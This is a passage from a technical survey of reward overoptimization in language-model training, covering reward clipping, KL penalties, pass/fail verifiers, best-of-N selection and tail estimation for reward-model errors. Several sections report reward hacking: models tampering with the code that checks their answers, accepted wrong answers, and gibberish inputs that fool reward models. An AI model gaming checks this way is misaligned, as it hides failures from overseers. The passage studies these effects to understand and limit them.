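Clipping lowers C's largest possible ratio under the quantilizer from 100 to 10, because 10% of the base distribution now shares the top score. In general, if a share $s$ of the base reaches the ceiling, neither a smaller $q$ nor a larger $N$ can raise any ratio above $1/s$. This strengthens the worst-case guarantee, but the method can no longer favor an excellent output over a good one when both reach the ceiling.

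Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the error's tail. In the earlier task, half of the base model's answers are right. Clipping scores at the 90th percentile makes best-of-N with a large $N$ return a random answer from the top 10%. With Student-t errors of one degree of freedom, clipping raises the share of right answers in the large-$N$ limit from 50% to 57%. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, it lowers that share from 100% to 87%.

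### When clipping changes the goal

Kwa and colleagues object that bounding the reward can misrepresent the goal when true value is itself heavy-tailed. Their example is a stock-trading agent, for which profit is the right reward and returns are heavy-tailed. If the reward is bounded, the agent has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

Suppose one strategy earns 1 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 1,000 on the other, for an average of −9.01 per day. If daily rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, its average becomes 0.98, so the agent would prefer it to a strategy that reliably earns 0.5. Clipping only the gains would avoid this mistake and still remove the heavy upper tail that Theorem 1 requires. But the agent would then reject a strategy that loses 1 on 99 days out of 100 and earns 1,000 on the other, even though it averages 9.01.

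They also reply that if the raw reward isn't the real goal anyway, rescaling it may do no harm. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip each change in the game's score to between −1 and 1. The same argument applies to reward models trained on human comparisons, whose scores are meaningful mainly as predictions of which answer people would prefer. Unlike a trading profit, a score of 1,000 from such a model doesn't measure an enormous amount of value.

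### Reward shaping in chat models

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to transform a reward model's scores. The method it proposes, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference answer and applies a sigmoid. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference.

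They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO, and another model compared its answers with the starting model's. The table gives length-adjusted win rates after one pass through the data, where 50% means no change.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one running standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
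| PAR | 70.8% |

The clipped reward probably failed because its ceiling rises with the running mean, which increases as the model's answers score higher. In separate runs, a fixed ceiling on the score reduced reward hacking, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

These results provide little evidence about the worst-case guarantees, because the main runs used a KL coefficient of 0.005, for which the cap $e^{1/\beta}$ is about $10^{87}$. Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to its effect on the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict rewards and that very large rewards destabilize. Consistent with this, PAR helped less under GRPO, which has no critic. Its main benefit was keeping the model good for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training, but it did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. PAR would not change best-of-N, because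 for a given prompt it is a strictly increasing function of the score.

### Pass/fail rewards

Reasoning models often train on a reward with only two values, depending on whether the answer passes a check, such as matching a known solution or passing a program's tests. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as $\beta$ goes to zero, the KL-regularized optimum approaches the base model conditioned on passing. If the base model passes with probability $s$, then in that limit every passing answer becomes $1/s$ times as likely and every failing answer has probability zero.

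This limit is a quantilizer with $q = s$, so Taylor's guarantee applies, but the guarantee is weak on tasks the base model rarely passes. A developer can also get this distribution without training, by sampling from the base model until an answer passes.

The optimum also keeps the base model's proportions among passing answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this as a baseline for studying wrong answers that a verifier accepts, called hacks in the paper. If 1% of a prompt's passing answers are hacks under the base model, then 1% are hacks at the optimum for every $\beta$. But on a hard prompt where the base model finds a correct answer one time in 1,000 and a hack one time in 100, the optimum approaches, as the KL penalty weakens, a policy that hacks 91% of the time.

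Real training can depart from this baseline because one set of weights serves all prompts. Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer per problem. Under the base model, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems. After training without a KL penalty, this share fell to 2.5% when the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64, the share averaged 16%, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The verifier's error rate was the same in both cases. A wrong answer accepted on only one problem is penalized on the other 63, and the shared weights carry that penalty over to the problem where it is accepted. With separate parameters for each problem, the share no longer depended on whether the accepted wrong answers were the same.

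*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger departure. Its models could solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the code that checked it. Of eight off-the-shelf models, only two learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on solutions written by a stronger model, of which about 1.2% cheated. After further reinforcement learning, one of these models cheated 96% of the time. Some models no longer produced correct solutions that they could find before. Conditioning the base model on passing could not cause this, because it raises the probability of every correct answer. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero.

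A pass/fail reward can rise while the share of correct answers falls. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the share of hacks among accepted answers rises from 10% to 40%, the reward improves even though correct answers fall from 54% to 48% of all answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the training record cannot reveal this problem. The verifier could accept the same answers in two situations, where the correct ones in the first are the hacks in the second. Training would produce identical records in both, and any update that reduced hacks in one would reduce correct answers in the other. Therefore, no method that uses only the policy and the verifier, including KL regularization, can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. That guarantee requires outside information, such as human checks on some accepted answers.

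Ties can also stop useful learning, because once nearly every answer passes, the reward no longer distinguishes better answers from worse ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that rewards based only on the final outcome saturated within a few steps and left little signal for later training.

### Training without a KL penalty

Some developers drop the KL penalty when training reasoning models. *DAPO* (2025) does so on the grounds that models trained on long chains of reasoning have to move far from their starting point anyway. It gives correct answers a reward of 1 and all others −1, using this rule-based reward to avoid the exploits common with learned reward models.

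Without the penalty, the guarantee on hidden cost disappears. As Dymetman points out, every policy that always passes then gets the same expected reward. A policy that always repeats one passing answer gets as much reward as the conditioned base model, even if that answer has an enormous hidden cost and the base model gives it one time in a billion. An exact verifier doesn't remove this risk if the cost comes from something it never checks, such as a program's side effects.

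A weak penalty may not help much either. The conditioned base model can be too complicated for a real network to represent, and a small $\beta$ then favours whichever policy the network can represent that passes most often. Dymetman illustrates this with a model that writes three symbols and passes if the first and last match. The base model passes about 35% of the time, so conditioning on passing would make no sequence more than about 2.9 times as likely. But the policy could not use the first symbol when choosing the last. At $\beta = 0.1$ it put 97% of its probability on a single sequence, making that sequence more than 5 times as likely as under the base model.

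Removing the KL penalty has had mixed results. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a coefficient of 0.0001 prevented this. For rewards between 0 and 1, that coefficient caps how much the optimal policy can multiply an action's reference probability at $e^{10{,}000}$, so a penalty this weak can stabilize training without giving any useful guarantee about rare actions.

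### Catastrophe with bounded rewards

In the model of Marklund and colleagues, catastrophe can occur even with bounded rewards. True reward always lies between −1 and 1, and the proxy may have ties. Catastrophe means that expected true reward falls below a safety threshold. This threshold is no higher than what the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designers' wishes would achieve. Because true reward is bounded, the loss is limited, unlike the hidden costs in Taylor's theorem.

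Their result concerns an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes the proxy. To stay above the threshold $v$, the proxy must carry at least

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{v_0} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-v_0}\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $v_0$ is slightly above the average true reward from maximizing an unrelated objective. The attainability $\alpha$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. Catastrophe follows if the proxy carries fewer bits than this.

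The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, and that they are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can reach. Knowing that one outcome is bad is therefore no help in predicting whether similar outcomes are bad. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of outcomes but none between groups. Real reward models are useful because they generalize more widely, so independence is the most doubtful assumption.

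The number of bits needed also varies enormously. With $v = 0.5$, $v_0 = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, it is about 2.3 million. At one bit per human comparison, that is a lot of comparisons but not an impossible number. Marklund and colleagues argue that specifying one safe outcome for a capable coding agent might take terabytes, and that the proxy would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes because any one of them is unlikely to be attainable.

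Clipping the proxy can't help it meet this requirement, because transforming a score never adds information about the true reward. Limiting optimization can help, as their theorem on moderate capabilities shows. That theorem uses a KL penalty and holds even with very few bits. However, it guarantees only that some proxy and some penalty strength do better than the best uninformed policy, so a developer's own proxy may not.

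## What has been measured about the tails of reward models

Whether a KL penalty is enough in practice depends on how the errors of real reward models are distributed. Researchers can't measure those errors directly without knowing the true value of each output, so they have instead studied the distribution of scores and searched for outputs with extreme scores. On tasks with checkable answers, they have also counted how many of the highest-scoring answers are correct.

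### Reading a tail from a sample

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts that Llama 7B-chat wrote after random five-token openings. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they ran an automated search for sequences with high Starling scores as well.

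One of their tools for judging the tails was the Hill estimator. It takes the $K$ largest values in a sample and averages the logarithm of their ratio to the next largest:

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{x_{(i)}}{x_{(K+1)}},$$

where $x_{(1)}$ is the largest value. If the tail is a power law $x^{-k}$, the result is close to $1/k$ for any $K$, so a plot of the estimate against $K$ levels off. With a lighter tail, the estimate keeps falling as $K$ shrinks and the calculation moves further out. The table gives the value that a large sample would produce.

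| Distribution of scores | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, tail $x^{-3}$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Standard normal | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| The same power law with 10 added to every score | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

In the top tenth, the first three distributions are almost indistinguishable, so a single estimate is of little use and only the trend as $K$ shrinks is informative. The estimate also depends on where zero is, because the estimator uses ratios, and the zero of a reward model trained on comparisons is arbitrary. In the last row, adding 10 to every power-law score makes the top 1% look like that of a normal distribution, although the estimate rises as $K$ shrinks, whereas for a normal distribution it falls.

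Quantile plots, which don't have this problem, pair the sorted scores with the values that a reference distribution would give at the same ranks. If the scores follow the reference distribution, apart from a shift or a change of scale, the points form a straight line. Against an exponential reference, the plot of a normal sample bends downward, while the plot of a heavy-tailed sample keeps getting steeper. Judging the tail depends mostly on the few highest points, which are also the noisiest.

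### What the first tests found

Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. The Hill estimate did not stabilize and the exponential plot curved downward, which both suggested a light tail. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens also looked normally distributed.

Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier in the exponential plot could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 at higher values and fluctuated at lower ones. Kwa and colleagues consider this consistent with a light tail, but a stable estimate of 0.20 would suggest a power law with an exponent of 5 if the estimate is the reciprocal of the exponent, as in the formula above. They give more weight to the result on Llama's text because a chat model is a more realistic base distribution than random tokens.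 *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* cites their paper as evidence that heavy tails arise in reward-model scores, but these measurements mostly suggest light tails.

The search produced a sequence that scored 2.24, compared with a base average of about −0.33. (The printed calculation subtracts a positive 0.33, but its result fits only a negative average.) The sequence had a probability of about $e^{-1340}$ under Llama, or one in 24,000 per token. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in average score. If scores are normal, a quantilizer with the same divergence would gain about 4.9 standard deviations.

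A similar calculation works for any extreme output that a search finds. If the output has base probability $e^{-L}$ and scores $G$ above the base average, a policy that produces it a small fraction $\alpha$ of the time gains about $\alpha G$ in average score, with a divergence of about $\alpha(L - \log(1/\alpha))$. $G$ therefore has to be large relative to $L$ for the gain to outweigh the KL penalty. For Starling's sequence, $L/G$ is about 520 nats per point, so the KL-regularized optimum would almost never produce it unless $\beta$ were below about 0.002. Catastrophic Goodhart requires outputs whose scores grow faster than their improbability in nats, and this search found none.

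Even a clearly light-tailed score would not prove that the error is light-tailed. If error and true value are independent, a heavy-tailed error does show up in the scores, because for any constant $c$

$$\Pr(U > t) \ge \Pr(X > t + c)\,\Pr(V > -c).$$

If $c$ is large enough to make the last factor positive, the right side has a heavy tail whenever $X$ does. If error and true value are not independent, a huge error can coincide with an equally huge loss of true value, and the two cancel in the score, as in the earlier example of a profitable trade that crashes the market. Kwa and colleagues mention in a footnote that error and true value could both be heavy-tailed while their sum is light-tailed, but they don't expect this in practice.

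### Extreme scores for meaningless text

Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that a stronger search might find higher scores. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, ran such a search on two newer reward models. Their method, TOMPA, trains a language model by reinforcement learning to find high-scoring inputs, using only the reward model's scores. It has no KL penalty and does not require the inputs to be readable. One of the reward models, built on Llama, ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2, and the other was built on Qwen. The table compares two versions of TOMPA against random tokens and GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

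| Input | Llama-based model: mean score | Share above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: mean score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Optimized, version 1 | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Optimized, version 2 | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

The optimized inputs were gibberish that mixed repeated fragments, code-like strings and pieces of several languages. Nearly all of them scored higher than GPT-5's answers, so the high averages were not due to a few outliers.

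Random sampling would not have revealed scores this high. The best and worst of eight random sequences per prompt differed by only 1.8 points on average under the Llama-based model. If those scores are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.64, and the optimized inputs score roughly 58 and 73 standard deviations above the random average.

Such scores don't prove that the tail is heavy. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a value 58 standard deviations above average is about $10^{-720}$. But a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more than $10^{10{,}000}$ sequences of 2,048 tokens, the maximum length in these tests. Even if scores were normally distributed, an enormous number of these sequences would score this high.

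Whether a KL penalty would exclude the gibberish depends on its probability under the base model. If an ordinary chat model gives each of 2,048 tokens a probability of one in ten on average, the whole sequence has a probability of about $e^{-4700}$. An advantage of 26 points over a good answer, as in version 2, would then outweigh the penalty only if $\beta$ were below about 0.006. A penalty of ordinary strength would therefore exclude the gibberish, but some of the training runs described earlier used coefficients of 0.005 or less, and others used no penalty.

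Zhang and colleagues also show that training can reach such inputs even when initial scores are low. Before training, version 2 averaged −18 on the Llama-based model, and only about 1% of its inputs beat GPT-5's answers. Scores on partial inputs are also poor predictors of scores on complete ones. In version 1, the first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30, so a developer who checked only shortened outputs would have missed the problem.

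### Whether the top-scoring answers are right

The best evidence about errors comes from tasks with checkable answers. *Whether or Where?*, the October 2026 paper whose theory of best-of-N appeared earlier, tested 13 reward models on five tasks (mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming), for 65 combinations. Four chat models supplied the answers, 32 for each prompt. The researchers took the share of right answers among the four with the highest scores and subtracted the share among all 32. A negative result means that choosing from the top four is worse than choosing at random.

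The difference was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all in programming. In the table, rank accuracy is how often the reward model ranks a right answer above a wrong one.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Top four minus all 32 (percentage points) | Best $N$ | Accuracy lost by $N = 32$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
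| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B had a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. The last four models did best at $N = 1$, where the reward model is ignored. They also ranked wrong programs above right ones more than half the time, so their errors extended beyond the tail, and an ordinary accuracy test on programming tasks would have revealed them.

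Kwa and colleagues had found that Starling-7B's scores on Llama's text looked light-tailed. On these programs, the answer it scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random answer. The tasks and base models differ, but the result shows that selecting answers with a reward model can do harm even when its scores looked light-tailed in an earlier test.

Compared with other wrong programs, the high-scoring ones were typically about 13% longer and more likely to parse without errors and to include documentation, but less likely to include worked examples or assertions. These correlations don't establish what caused the high scores.

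The results also depended on which model wrote the programs. The four answers that Eurus-7B scored highest were 13 points better than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them and 13 points worse when Claude 3 Haiku did. For each of the other five reward models in the table, the top answers were also better than average for some chat models and worse for others. Selecting with a reward model may therefore be safe on one base distribution and unsafe on another, even for the same task.

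The researchers then tested whether this measurement could guide the choice of $N$. They split the prompts in half and computed the top-four difference on one half. If the difference was negative, they capped $N$ at the value that had worked best on that half; otherwise they kept $N = 32$. They evaluated the choice on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the test. Compared with always using $N = 32$, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over all 65 combinations and 9.2 points over the six in the table. Soft best-of-N, using the ranks of all 32 answers, raised it by 0.68 and 9.2 points respectively. The cap is useful, but not clearly better than soft best-of-N.

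The researchers also compared methods for predicting where a cap would help. They scored each method by the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the cap helped than to a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Predictor | Needs correct answers? | Chance of ranking the two cases correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Top four minus all 32 | Yes | 98% |
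| Low rank accuracy | Yes | 97% |
| Spread of the highest scores | No | 36% |

The two predictors that use correct answers performed about equally well. The spread of the scores predicted no better than guessing (interval 13% to 59%). These comparisons are rough because the cap clearly helped in only nine of the 130 halves, but they match the theory that one cannot tell from the distribution of scores alone whether the highest scores are errors.

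A second experiment tested four reward models on mathematics problems, with $N$ up to 256. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no statistically clear decline with any of them. The one clear failure came when Tulu-3 8B saw only the answer. Accuracy peaked at $N = 4$ and fell by 6 points by $N = 256$. There was no longer a clear decline when a placeholder replaced the question and the usual conversation format was kept. The missing question alone therefore can't explain the failure, and the unusual format may have contributed.

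### Adjusting selection for each prompt

Hsu and colleagues use a Hill estimate to decide how cautiously to select answers to each prompt. Their method, Best-of-Tails, scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and examines how closely they crowd towards the maximum:

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1 - r_{(K+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}}.$$

In the underlying model, a fraction of about $u^{1/\kappa}$ of the answers scores within $u$ of the maximum. For $\kappa = 2$, 10% of answers are within 0.01 of the maximum, but for $\kappa = 0.5$ only one in 10,000 is. A heavy tail in this model means a large $\kappa$.

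The estimate then sets the order of the penalty,

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa + \kappa_0},$$

where $\kappa_0$ is a chosen reference value. The penalty is a Tsallis divergence, from a family that includes KL at order 1 and chi-squared at order 2. The method chooses among the sampled answers at random, with weights proportional to

$$\left[1 + (\alpha - 1)\frac{r}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha - 1)},$$

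where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and two answers score 1 and 0.5. The better-scoring answer gets 148 times the weight of the other as $\alpha$ approaches 1, 2.9 times at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 1.8 times at $\alpha = 2$. Even a small rise in $\alpha$ above 1 therefore makes selection much more cautious.

The experiments tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with three base models, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. Best-of-N and its softer exponential version typically gained accuracy at first and then lost it as $N$ grew. The chi-squared method avoided this decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails also avoided the decline and reached higher accuracy than the chi-squared method. In a separate test on 500 prompts, the estimates varied widely between prompts, which supports adjusting the penalty for each prompt.

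The approach makes sense because a cautious rule gives up little proxy reward when many answers score near the maximum, as the average score is then already high. But the estimate contains no information about errors, so it can be the same for a prompt with many excellent answers and one with many exploits.

The estimate is also noisy. In the experiments $K$ was about $\sqrt{N}$, so 50 samples leave only seven values to average, and the standard error is about 38% of the estimate. Hsu and colleagues warn about samples smaller than 50 and about scores that form several clusters. *Whether or Where?* does not test Best-of-Tails because its data lack the scaled scores that the method needs. It reports a poor result for score spread, but that is a different statistic, so the result doesn't show how well this estimate works.

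### How the best achievable value depends on data

In experiments on overoptimization first released in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true value changed as optimization increased. They used a large reward model to define true value and trained smaller models on its judgements. True value first rose roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, then fell. They also varied the amount of training data but did not find a clean law for its effect.

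Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a law. Suppose that true values are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons to learn from and a KL limit of $K$ nats, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with $K$ is the limit for normal distributions given earlier. The other part holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. About $2pM$ of those responses are relevant, and the formula bounds the average value of the best of them. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, any divergence beyond 8.7 nats cannot raise this limit.

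They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true value and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true value that best-of-N reached for $N$ up to 8,192. When every label was accurate, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation in this peak. When random noise changed a third of the labels, the line explained about 95 or 96%.

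The exact form of the law is less certain than these figures suggest, because $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range and other slowly growing functions fit almost as well. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\log M$ accounted for 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for the square root, and the line fitted slightly better when labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, the square root fitted better when labels were accurate. Under either form, the returns to data diminish quickly. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would take about $10^{11}$ comparisons.

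According to this work, improvement can stop even without heavy tails, because a proxy contains only as much information as its training data. That doesn't explain why true value would then fall. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the ideal proxy is the expected true value given the comparisons, and optimizing that proxy harder never lowers true value on average. A decline therefore requires a proxy that systematically misjudges some responses. The experiments can't reveal errors that the proxy shares with the large reward model, and even $N = 8{,}192$ corresponds to only about 8 nats of divergence.

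### What samples can't rule out

If a defect affects only the top fraction $d$ of outputs by score, $n$ samples miss it with probability $(1-d)^n$. That is about 37% for $n = 1/d$ and 5% for $n = 3/d$. So if an event never occurs in $n$ samples, its probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

Even if none of Starling's 16,000 scores on Llama's text had been enormous, that would only show that such scores are rarer than about one in 5,300. An event at that rate could still do serious harm, because a policy within 1 nat of the base could produce it 17% of the time and a policy within 10 nats could produce it every time. Best-of-100 would keep it below 2%. The $3/n$ rule also assumes that the samples come from the distribution that optimization will start from and that the developer can recognize the event, but a developer may not recognize hidden damage.

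A sample can also look light-tailed because it contains none of the heavy-tailed errors. Suppose errors are normal except that one output in 100,000 has an error from a power law. There is an 85% chance that 16,000 sampled outputs include no such error, and then every plot will look normal. Similarly, a best-of-N curve can rise throughout the sampled range and decline at larger N, so *Whether or Where?* advises developers never to extrapolate the curve beyond the number of answers they have sampled for each prompt.

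Estimating the probability of rarer events requires an assumption about the tail. One method extends the Hill estimate. If $K$ of $n$ scores exceed $x_{(K+1)}$, the estimated chance of exceeding a higher level $x$ is

$$\frac{K}{n}\left(\frac{x}{x_{(K+1)}}\right)^{-1/\hat\gamma}.$$

This assumes that the tail follows a single power law from $x_{(K+1)}$ upward. When that is wrong, the resulting probability can be far too high or far too low. For a standard normal distribution, the estimate from the top 1% is 0.13, and the formula gives a chance of about 7 in a million of exceeding 6, but the real chance is about one in a billion. For the power law with 10 added to every score, the estimate is also 0.13, and the formula gives a chance of about 2 in a billion of exceeding 110, but the real chance is one in a million. In both cases, the estimate would be the same if there were also a rare group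 of much larger errors that the sample happened to miss.
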